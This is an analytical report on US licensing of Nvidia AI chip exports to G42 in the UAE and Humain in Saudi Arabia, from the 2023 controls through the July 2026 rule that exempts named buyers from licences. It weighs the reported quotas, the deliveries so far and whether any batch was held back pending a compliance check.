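# Staged deliveries of US AI chips to Gulf data centre campuses, and what happens if a compliance check fails

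## Why AI chips for the Gulf needed American permission

The United States restricts exports of the chips used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). Since November 2023 those restrictions have applied to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, two oil states that want to host large AI data centres and rely on American-designed chips to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports, decides who may receive the chips. In 2025 the American and Emirati governments reportedly reached a preliminary understanding on up to 500,000 chips a year, with BIS authorising them in batches and attaching conditions. Under staged release, each new batch depends on how the buyer has behaved with the earlier ones. The value of this approach depends on what a compliance check (a report, an audit or a site inspection)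 could detect and what would happen if the buyer failed it.

### Chips by the tens of thousands

AI software needs to do an enormous number of simple calculations at the same time. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the chips used for this as semiconductors optimised for parallel computation. The industry mostly calls them GPUs, after the graphics processors they descend from.

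The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) classifies chips using a score called total processing performance, which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The strictest controls cover any chip that scores 4,800 or more, and any chip that scores 1,600 or more if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from ordering more of the smaller chips and wiring them together.

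A single chip is far too slow to train a leading AI model. In January 2025 US officials proposed controls on the most advanced models, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The chip they used as a yardstick that month scored about 15,800 on their performance measure, equivalent to nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At full speed, it would need some 1,600 years to reach the threshold. Fifty thousand of them would need less than twelve days in theory, but rather longer in practice, because chips in a cluster spend part of their time waiting for one another's results. Because the chips exchange results constantly, operators put them in one building or on one campus and link them with very fast cables.

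### The licence and what it is for

An export licence is BIS's permission for a specific export to a specific buyer, and BIS can attach conditions to it. The agency's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They extend to certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, so they cover a chip designed in California and manufactured in Taiwan.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, to target China. A year later it extended the licence requirement to countries on its D:1, D:4 and D:5 lists, except those also on one of two lists of favoured partners. The UAE was on D:4, as the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* noted at the time. *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, lists the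 UAE and Saudi Arabia among more than forty countries covered. The UAE kept that status until July 2026, when BIS (2026) moved it to a partner list.

China was still the reason for the licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to close off routes to China through third countries, especially those whose AI companies and researchers had Chinese ties, rather than deny chips to the Gulf. For most of the newly covered countries, officials would start from a presumption of approval unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That presumption formally applied to Emirati companies, but the licence requirement let Washington examine each buyer first and set terms.

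Those terms are meant to prevent three harms. The first is diversion, which means moving chips to a place or user that the authorisation does not allow, for instance by reselling them into China. The second is remote access, where a user in China rents chips over a network while the chips stay in Abu Dhabi. BIS noted in 2023 that credible public reporting had already identified Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres outside China. It did not regard the problem as solved, and asked cloud companies to comment on possible customer-identity rules. The third is theft of model weights, the files of numbers that hold a trained model. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it, and a company that runs its best models in the Gulf has to keep a copy of those files there.

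### The buyers

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, is the most important Emirati company in this story. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Its subsidiary Core42 sells cloud and AI services, and another, Khazna, handles data centres. American officials worried about G42's past dealings with Chinese firms such as Huawei, and the company partly addressed their concerns. Chavez records that it removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in various Chinese technology companies.

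Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. The two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a contract between companies, though both governments helped negotiate it. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and the contract provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. In September 2024 the US government approved chips for a facility that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centres. By Chavez's reading, the agreement and that approval appear to cover only the systems Microsoft runs, which leaves out much of what G42 might want to do with its own chips.

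Saudi Arabia's counterpart is Humain, a company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs. It launched in May 2025 and immediately announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion with Amazon's cloud division and a separate plan to buy chips from Nvidia and run them itself.

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle belong to a small group of very large cloud companies, usually called hyperscalers, that rent out computing power from data centres around the world. A chip in Abu Dhabi may belong to one of them or to G42, and American policy has long treated the two cases differently.

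### Two earlier attempts to tie chips to conduct

In October 2024 BIS opened a route for trusted operators, the Data Center Validated End-User programme. An approved operator could receive chips without a fresh licence for each export. The price was disclosure. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant had to submit:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law or some exceptional circumstance prevented it;
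- an account of its dealings with organisations on US sanctions and export blacklists;
- its plans for physical security, cybersecurity and staff access;
- a plan describing how much computing power each use would require.

The operator's government also had to give Washington assurances about safe use. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments then decided together, with Commerce chairing, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

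Once approved, the operator could use the chips only in its own authorised facilities. It needed further permission to transfer them to anyone else, even within the same country. Twice a year it had to report its stock of chips, when they had arrived, who had received them, and how it and its customers were using the computing power. US officials could review the records on site, and they could revise, suspend or revoke the operator's status in whole or in part. The rule set no general limit on quantity, so an operator in good standing could keep ordering.

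BIS expected ten applications to the programme. Little of the Gulf trade seems to have gone through it. Writing a year later, Chavez found no public report that any of the four big Gulf projects in his study had validated status.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for the strongest chips everywhere in the world but exempted most buyers in 18 allied countries. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is on the list of allies in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation. For such countries, BIS would generally approve licences up to a national cap and refuse them after that. The cap was equivalent to 50,000 advanced chips, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and a government could double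 it by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

The regulation limited total processing performance rather than the number of chips. Each country got 790 million points for 2025 to 2027, or 15,800 for each of the 50,000 chips in the White House's figure. A newer chip with twice the performance would have used twice as much of the allowance.

Large operators could get allowances outside the national cap. An American or allied hyperscaler could apply for "universal" status, which would let it build in most of the world. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), it would have to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies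 also had to keep half of their chips in the United States. A company like G42 could seek "national" status, one country at a time, provided its government had an arrangement with the United States. Its ceiling would have risen from the equivalent of about 40,000 chips in early 2025 to 100,000 by the end of that year and 320,000 in 2027.

The ceiling rose in stages, every quarter, whether or not an inspector had visited. Breaking the rules could bring penalties, including loss of status in one country or worldwide and refusal of further chips or licences.

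Operators had to count their chips at each facility every six months, including those lost, broken or resold, and tell BIS whenever they fell short of a requirement. An outside assessor had to certify their security every year against a demanding US government standard. The text banned windows in server core areas and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators could not use advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese suppliers, or let former employees of the Chinese government or military enter the data centre unescorted. They had to store the most advanced model weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could flow out through any connection to those machines. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could verify that their chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to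 nearby secure servers.

The second scheme's controls on remote access were weaker than the first's in one respect. Under the 2024 programme, operators had to report twice a year on what their customers were doing with the computing power. In AGORA's copy of the 2025 version, holders of national status only had to list their customers in that report. Operators did have to keep usage logs, and they needed permission to train the most advanced models in the Gulf or for customers from outside the allied group. They could still rent out chips to run finished models, but had to keep Chinese military and intelligence bodies from benefiting.

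None of this took effect, because on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the insult to dozens of countries that the rule would have put in a second tier. Enforcement staff were told to ignore the rule while BIS prepared a formal repeal and a replacement. The rescission also ended the plan for export controls on model weights, which Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes as the first of their kind. The 2023 licence requirement still applied to the Gulf, without the caps or the rulebook for operators.

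### The campus in Abu Dhabi

On May 15, 2025, the day the Diffusion Rule's duties would have begun, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a joint AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned ten-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on which OpenAI would run its models, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank also taking part.

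Developers describe such sites in gigawatts because the electricity supply, for the chips and for cooling them, limits how many can run. A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor, but it is hard to convert into a number of chips. Chavez reports that about 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips are expected for the 1-gigawatt cluster, or 10 kilowatts a chip. For Humain's planned 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia, he gives a first delivery of 18,000 of the same model, or nearly 28 kilowatts a chip. Both figures compare an early delivery with the planned capacity of a whole site, so the gap between them doesn't reflect the chip's power needs, and the deliveries probably understate how many chips a full site could hold. Chavez estimates that the 5-gigawatt campus could take at least hundreds of thousands.

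The UAE promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion" at the unveiling. The two governments also pledged to tighten checks on who uses the computing power, which they reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. In October 2025, Chavez still described the detailed security conditions and the means of enforcing them as unresolved.

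## What was agreed, licensed and delivered up to June 2026

The figure of 500,000 chips a year comes from anonymous sources. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported it on May 13, 2025, two days before the presidents met in Abu Dhabi. The sources said the deal would let the UAE import that many of the most advanced chips on the market each year until 2027, with one fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. They also said that the two sides were still negotiating and that the terms could change.

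Two days later, Reuters reported much the same from two sources of its own, in an article carried by the Malay Mail. They said the deal would last at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030, with 100,000 chips a year going to G42 and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. One of them said a working group would later define an advanced AI chip and set the security requirements; if that is right, the negotiators had agreed on the number of chips before settling either question.

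The reported figures are consistent. Hawkins and colleagues' sources expected G42 to buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. The Diffusion Rule, which used this Nvidia chip as a yardstick, would have let a company like G42 hold about 320,000 of them by 2027, so the new deal would have given G42 three to five times as much. Bloomberg's sources said about four times, and Reuters reported a tripling or quadrupling. Such similar estimates suggest that the sources knew the same draft, but they don't show whether it became the final agreement.

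US officials had at one point planned to approve only about 100,000 chips a year, rather than half a million, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, a Bloomberg story from October 2025. Some of them felt the United States had got too little in return for the increase, particularly on China.

### What the two governments put in writing

The three main accounts of the agreement that the American and Emirati governments published in mid-May do not give the number of chips, how they would be split between buyers, or an end date. The U.S. Department of Commerce let "approved cloud service providers" use the campus alongside the hyperscalers, a phrase broad enough to include G42's own cloud business. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres.

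The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) records that the two countries signed an AI agreement, in which the UAE committed to preventing diversion and bringing its national security rules closer to American ones. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' four-paragraph *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) mentions a 1-gigawatt data centre that would meet "robust US security standards", and a working group, due within 30 days, to monitor progress. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* pointed out that the American statements did not identify the chips.

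Officials later came close to confirming the reported terms. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the advanced chips in the UAE, which is consistent with the reported 80% but does not establish that figure. In a late June letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) still called the 500,000 cap "reported".

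In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told a congressional hearing that the quota was "obviously substantial" and that he knew of no plans to authorise more chips on top of it. MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026), a repost of an article from the Gulf business site AGBI, reports the exchange. Helberg's quoted words amount to an official acknowledgement that a quota existed, but they don't include its size. The article's figure of 500,000 comes from the journalist.

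### Dollar for dollar

The governments disclosed more about money. The White House said the UAE had agreed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Reuters' sources described a narrower commitment, under which G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built in the UAE. By October, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star described a purely financial commitment, under which the UAE would match the value of the chips it received, dollar for dollar, with investment in the United States.

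These are different obligations. A data centre costs more than the chips inside it, so matching each data centre would cost the Emiratis more than matching the chip invoices. A general promise to invest might not produce any data centres. The White House's list of Emirati deals that week included a $4 billion aluminium smelter, and no official has explained whether such a project would count towards the match.

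Funding should not have been the main difficulty. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data centre directory, puts the capital cost of the campus's first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion, equivalent to $38 billion per gigawatt. The UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year. But Lutnick wanted specific projects, and the UAE had not broken the pledge down into any.

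In early October 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the deal had stalled nearly five months after its signing, according to a summary by the financial news site investingLive. Lutnick, whose department had to approve the exports, insisted that the Emiratis finalise their American investments first. Officials also worried that the UAE's ties to China could let the Chinese AI industry benefit from the chips. The delay frustrated Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

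Progress on Emirati investment in the US does seem to have been needed before BIS issued licences. When it finally issued some, a US official told Bloomberg that the approval had followed concrete Emirati plans for a reciprocal amount of investment, but would not say how much. Other people familiar with the matter said the timing of further licences would depend partly on how the UAE's investment plans developed. This was a form of staged release tied to the buyer's investment in the US, which Lutnick could not have assessed through a compliance check at an Abu Dhabi data centre.

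### American operators first

On October 10, 2025, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* reported that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers, including Oracle, to use in Emirati projects. It again cited unnamed people. On the record, a Commerce Department spokesperson said only that the department was "fully committed" to the partnership.

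G42 got nothing in this round. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that G42's safeguards already exceeded licence conditions, and reports that G42 had obtained Nvidia chips under Biden-era licences. Nobody in these reports suggests that G42 had failed a compliance check. Rachel Ziemba, an outside analyst, thought the delay might be due to "bandwidth issues" in the administration.

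In a November 2025 blog post, Microsoft wrote that Biden-era licences had allowed it to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE, using a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. In September 2025 it became the first company to win such licences under the Trump administration, for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s. The hardware would include the much newer GB300. Since the press only learned of the American licences in October, Microsoft's and Oracle's approvals were probably part of the same round.

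The second figure is in A100 equivalents. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Deepens UAE AI Push with $15B Investment* gave it as 60,400 GB300s, which overstates the licence several times over. The A100 dates from 2020 and scores just under 5,000 on the US performance measure, about a third of the H100's 15,800. A GB300 performs like roughly two and a half H100s. On those ratios, 60,400 A100s equal about 19,000 H100s, or 7,500 GB300s. Microsoft has not explained its own conversion, so the GB300 estimate could be off by a fair amount, but it is nowhere near 60,000. That estimate is less than 2% of the 400,000 chips a year that the draft reportedly set aside for American companies.

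The other American buyers probably received permission for much more. At Epoch AI's costs, $3 billion would pay for about 40,000 of the newest chips and the data centre to house them, or for more chips if the licence value covers only hardware. This estimate is a guess based on the word "several". BIS does not normally publish its licences, and Oracle's quantity is not public.

Microsoft's history also resembles staged release, but neither Microsoft nor BIS has said that BIS reviewed the company's handling of its earlier chips before approving more. Microsoft received a modest number of chips, met what it calls strong cybersecurity and national security conditions, and then got a larger licence with "updated and stringent" safeguards, which its president, Brad Smith, described as very strict. The company credits its compliance work only for the earlier licences. It presented its own approval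 as a "first step" towards Emirati access, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*.

### 35,000 chips each

On November 19, 2025, the US Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that it had authorised exports to G42 and to Saudi Arabia's Humain. The two companies could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". This is the firmest number in the arrangement because a named government body published it, but the wording doesn't make clear whether the limit was 35,000 each or 35,000 between them. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, took it to mean each, as did the rest of the press, and neither company has disputed that.

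The approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Commerce Department did not publish them, and Hawkins's sources in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* declined to describe them. G42 (2025) announced that its own compliance framework would govern the chips. Commerce officials wrote that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance on an ongoing basis. The present tense is odd, since the approvals had supposedly been granted on those terms. BIS may only have been explaining finished conditions to the buyers, or it may have announced the approvals before everyone had agreed on the details.

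Two months later the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that favours the exports, asked the department to publish the requirements and set a clear timetable for delivery after approval. It argued that chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear, and that companies cannot plan gigawatt-sized sites around conditions they cannot read.

Another possible explanation for the approval is the business ties between G42's chairman and President Trump's family. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) notes that the licences came after the chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, spent half a billion dollars on a stake in a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had set up with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. When Democrats raised the purchase at the February 2026 hearing, Helberg rejected the suggestion of improper conduct, saying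 the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway. The timing is suggestive but does not establish that the purchase influenced the approval.

### A first batch of unknown size

Humain's chips arrived first. Its chief executive announced a shipment on December 29, 2025, but gave no quantity (Saudi Gazette, *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips*, 2025). The company has since opened a cloud service on Blackwell hardware. It plans to expand the service to about 35 megawatts by mid-2027, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*. That would be enough for between a third and a half of 35,000 chips. Unless Humain is putting the rest elsewhere, it may be short of working data centre space as well as hardware.

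On May 8, 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that a "first batch" of advanced chips had arrived and that more were "on the way". The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) does not include the number of chips or the recipient. According to Ata's *Al Otaiba*, the ambassador expected further deliveries in the coming months.

The shipment Al Otaiba described cannot have been the first of Nvidia's AI chips to reach the UAE, since Microsoft already had thousands of older ones there. He presumably meant the first under the 2025 agreement. It is less clear whether the chips were for G42 or Microsoft. Just Security wrote in July that only the "first batch", of unstated size, had reached G42 by then. That may well be right, but the phrase is Al Otaiba's. A May delivery could also have been Microsoft's, since Smith had told Reuters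 in November that the company's newly licensed chips would arrive "in a matter of months".

Public evidence up to the end of June 2026 shows only one delivery that probably went to G42, and doesn't show how many chips it contained. If the delivery came under the November licence, it can't have exceeded the equivalent of 35,000 chips. In February, it was unclear whether the UAE had received more than that, according to the AGBI article.

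Several things could explain the slow pace. BIS had lost staff, with turnover of nearly 20%, and was processing about a quarter fewer licences, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Reviews were taking months. Then, during the war with Iran, drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and air strikes disrupted Gulf ports. The main campus was also unfinished, and Epoch AI expected its first two buildings to start running only in December 2026. An outsider therefore could not conclude from a gap between shipments that BIS was holding chips back because of a compliance problem.

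### How much 35,000 chips amounts to

The November approval was small compared with the reported terms. It covered 7% of one year's cap of 500,000 chips and 35% of G42's yearly share of 100,000. If the deal ran for the three years from 2025 to 2027, G42 could expect 300,000 chips in total, and the licence covered less than 12% of them. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, told Semafor that the campus was "going to require a lot more" (*Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more*, 2025).

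These percentages assume that the licence and the cap count the same thing, but published estimates of the chips' power needs raise some doubt about that. Just Security wrote that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, or nearly 2.9 kilowatts each. The Middle East Institute estimates roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts each, so 35,000 would need only 70 megawatts.

Most of the other evidence favours 2 kilowatts a chip. Lennart Heim, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, estimated that the full 5 gigawatts could power 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, as Fast Company Middle East reported, which works out at 2 kilowatts each. The figures for Stargate UAE give the same ratio. *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025), a Reuters story in Gulf Today, gives 100,000 chips for the part that would open in 2026, and *Global tech alliance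 launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an announcement on the website of the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, describes that part as a 200-megawatt cluster. Dividing the whole gigawatt by 100,000 chips gives 10 kilowatts a chip, which is five times too high because those chips are only for the 200-megawatt cluster.

Part of the remaining gap may arise because people use "GB300" to mean either one GPU or a unit of one Grace processor and two GPUs. "GB" stands for Grace Blackwell, Nvidia's pairing of its Grace central processor with its Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia's rack-sized system has 36 Grace processors and 72 GPUs, two for each Grace processor. If the Commerce Department meant the larger unit, its licence covers twice as many GPUs.

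| If one GB300 means | GPUs licensed to G42 | Share of a year's cap | Share of G42's yearly part | Power at 2 kW per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one GPU | 35,000 | 7% | 35% | 70 MW |
| a unit with two GPUs | 70,000 | 14% | 70% | 140 MW |

The cap percentages in the lower row assume that the 500,000 are single GPUs. Just Security's figure of 100 megawatts falls between the two rows, so the counting unit alone can't explain it. The figure could include cooling, since 70 megawatts of computing equipment plus a generous 40% for cooling and electrical losses comes to 98 megawatts. The single-GPU reading is more natural because the department wrote of "chips", and the usual figures of 7% and 35% assume it. But Semafor also reported that the licence gave G42 the chips it needed for the first phase of the campus. If that phase is the 200-megawatt cluster, 35,000 GPUs would fill only about a third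 of it, and the claim makes sense only if the licence covers more GPUs or another company provides the rest.

Oracle might well do so, and that raises a problem with the 80/20 split. OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE, but Epoch AI thinks G42 is the likely owner of the chips. The press accounts don't make clear whether a chip that G42 owns and OpenAI uses counts towards G42's 20% or the American companies' 80%. If chips are counted by owner, a project for an American customer could use up G42's allowance, but if they are counted by user, G42 could own far more than 20% of the chips in the country.

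A cap on the number of chips also loosens over time, because each new generation of chip does more. For this reason, the House committee asked Lutnick to write agreements in terms of total computing power. In Epoch AI's projections for Stargate UAE, for example, the first 200 megawatts would provide the equivalent of 253,000 H100s and the full gigawatt in 2028 would provide about 2 million, or about eight times the computing power for five times the electricity.

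### Whether any batch waited on a check

People often describe the arrangement as a cap, with most of the chips reserved for American companies and the rest released as G42 passes checks. The evidence for the cap comes from anonymous sources and from Helberg, who acknowledged that there was a quota. Officials openly stated a preference for American operators, but the 80/20 ratio also comes from unnamed people. The Commerce Department confirmed that G42's licence had security and reporting conditions and that BIS would monitor them. It did not describe any later batch or say that one would depend on the results of that monitoring.

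After the US-UAE working group met on March 26, 2026, the State Department reaffirmed "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). This was the closest thing to an official description of chips being released after checks. It links future chips to present behaviour, but in diplomatic language that sets no quantity, test or deadline for passing one.

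Al Otaiba's mention of a "first batch" doesn't show that BIS released the chips in stages. A licence for up to 35,000 chips lets the seller ship them in several loads, and the ones "on the way" in May could have been the remainder of what BIS had approved in November. Staged release in the full sense would have required BIS to grant G42 a second authorisation after reviewing how it had handled the first. No such authorisation had come to light by July 2026, when BIS made named Emirati companies eligible to receive advanced chips without a licence, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The only condition reported to have held up a batch was Lutnick's demand for investment.

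## The July 2026 rule that ended licences for named buyers

On July 10, 2026, BIS stopped requiring export licences for AI chips bound for G42, its subsidiary Core42, the Emirati government or the UAE operations of eight American technology companies. Until then, G42's only publicly known allowance from the Trump administration was the November 2025 licence, which covered up to the equivalent of 35,000 chips. The new rule doesn't limit the number of chips. BIS put it into force immediately, without a public comment period, and it appeared in the Federal Register four days later as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

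BIS gave mostly military and commercial reasons for the rule. It cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its part in Operation Epic Fury (the 2026 American campaign against Iran) and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also praised the UAE's export controls and noted that BIS keeps an export control officer in the country. It did not mention how G42 had handled the chips it already had, which under staged release would have determined whether G42 received the next batch.

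The war may have mattered more than any audit. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, approached the White House directly after the fighting began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TNW's September 2026 article *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

### A favoured country with an exception for chips

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, which help determine what needs a licence and which exceptions exporters can use. It took the UAE off D:3 and D:4, its lists of countries that raise concerns about chemical, biological and missile technology. It then added the UAE to A:5, a favoured group that includes India, South Korea and several European states.

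The move alone would have allowed AI chips to go anywhere in the UAE without a licence, because BIS was not enforcing its chip licence requirement for A:5 countries. BIS therefore made an exception for the UAE, where chips still need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on the approved-entity list (Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations). The requirement covers the most powerful chips and a second tier of weaker ones.

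Under the condition about end users, an exporter would need a licence if Core42 took delivery of a server for an Emirati bank that would own and use it, because the bank is not on the list. BIS did not explain in the rule whether a cloud customer, such as a bank that only rents computing power from Core42, also counts as an end user. Presumably it does not, since otherwise G42's cloud business could hardly use the exemption, but the list would then do little to restrict remote access to the chips.

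*US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) objects to press coverage that described military goods, satellites and AI hardware as licence-free for the UAE. The objection is right for the country as a whole and for military goods, which still need either a licence or an exception with conditions attached, but chips going to a listed buyer are licence-free. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), the same-day Reuters report, limited the claim to the Emirati government and approved companies.

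### Who can buy without a licence

| Buyer | AI chips without a licence | Wider exception for other sensitive goods | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

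The wider exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, lets exporters ship many sensitive goods without an individual licence if they meet conditions on certification, notification and record-keeping. BIS wanted the American companies to have it so that they could bring in data centre equipment such as thermal imaging cameras for security. G42 can import the chips without a licence, but it cannot use Strategic Trade Authorization to import the cameras.

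The government entry now allows the Emirati armed forces to import AI chips in any quantity, but BIS excluded state-owned corporations and anyone working for the government under a contract or grant. Khazna, G42's data centre arm, is not listed by name, and only the American companies' approvals extend automatically to subsidiaries. That may not matter if Khazna only provides the building, but it could if Khazna took delivery of the chips.

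BIS also left the address column blank for G42 and Core42. A note allows exporters to ship to any of their addresses in the UAE, although it refers, apparently by mistake, to the wider exception, which neither company can use. BIS did not restrict the two companies to particular sites, whereas the 2024 programme for trusted operators covered only authorised facilities.

### April 6, 2027

G42 and Core42 got approval for 270 days. A note in the regulation makes it expire automatically on April 6, 2027, "absent subsequent notice by BIS". In the preamble, which explains the rule but isn't part of the regulation, BIS wrote that if the two companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date, they will have to apply to keep their approved status.

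The preamble implies that G42 would keep its approval if it had become American in time, but under the note the approval ends on April 6 regardless of who owns the company, unless BIS acts first. Even if G42 became American, it would be wise to get something in writing from BIS.

The published regulation gives April 6 as the expiry date, but some lawyers have given other dates. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues, gives April 10, which is 270 days after the rule was published on July 14 rather than after it took effect. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) puts the expiry 270 days after April 6, evidently by mistake.

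Morgan Lewis also points out a harder problem, which is that BIS did not define what it means to "become" a US company. G42 could move its headquarters to the United States, incorporate there or sell a majority of its shares to Americans. It could set up a holding company in Delaware and still belong entirely to Emirati investors, or it could have an American majority owner and keep its headquarters, staff and chips in Abu Dhabi. BIS described the eight American firms as "U.S.-headquartered" but used different words for G42, so it isn't safe to assume that the same test applies.

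In mid-July the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By early September, Bloomberg's unnamed sources were describing exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, TNW reported, with a new US-based vehicle as another option. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on confidential discussions. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares, as does Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. No buyer or completed deal had become public by early December 2026.

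The regulation only partly supports TNW's argument that American ownership is attractive because it is "the only structure that does not need renewing". If G42 sold a majority to an American investment fund, it would keep its current list entry and expiry date until BIS changed the entry. Selling a majority to Microsoft could work better, because BIS's approval of the eight American companies has no expiry date and covers their subsidiaries, which would normally include a company majority-owned by Microsoft. BIS has not confirmed that reading, and the Emirati government might not want to hand its leading AI company to a single American firm.

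If the approval lapses, exporters will need a licence to send G42 new chips, but the expiry clause does not require installed chips to be removed. G42 therefore has a reason to buy early. Between July and April it can order as many chips as Nvidia will sell it, so until the main campus is finished, its tightest limit may be how much working data centre space it has.

### Getting onto the list

Any company in the UAE can ask to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion from BIS, including the local operation of an American firm that BIS did not name. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Commerce Secretary can approve a company for chips, for the wider exception or for both. BIS has another five days to notify the company and, if it is approved, begin adding it to the list.

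Unlike the 2024 programme, the new procedure gives the decision to one cabinet member, who must consult two others, and gives the Defense and Energy departments no formal role. For the wider exception, BIS promised a case-by-case assessment that includes "the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record". The passage on chips does not repeat that test, though it would be strange to ignore a company's record there.

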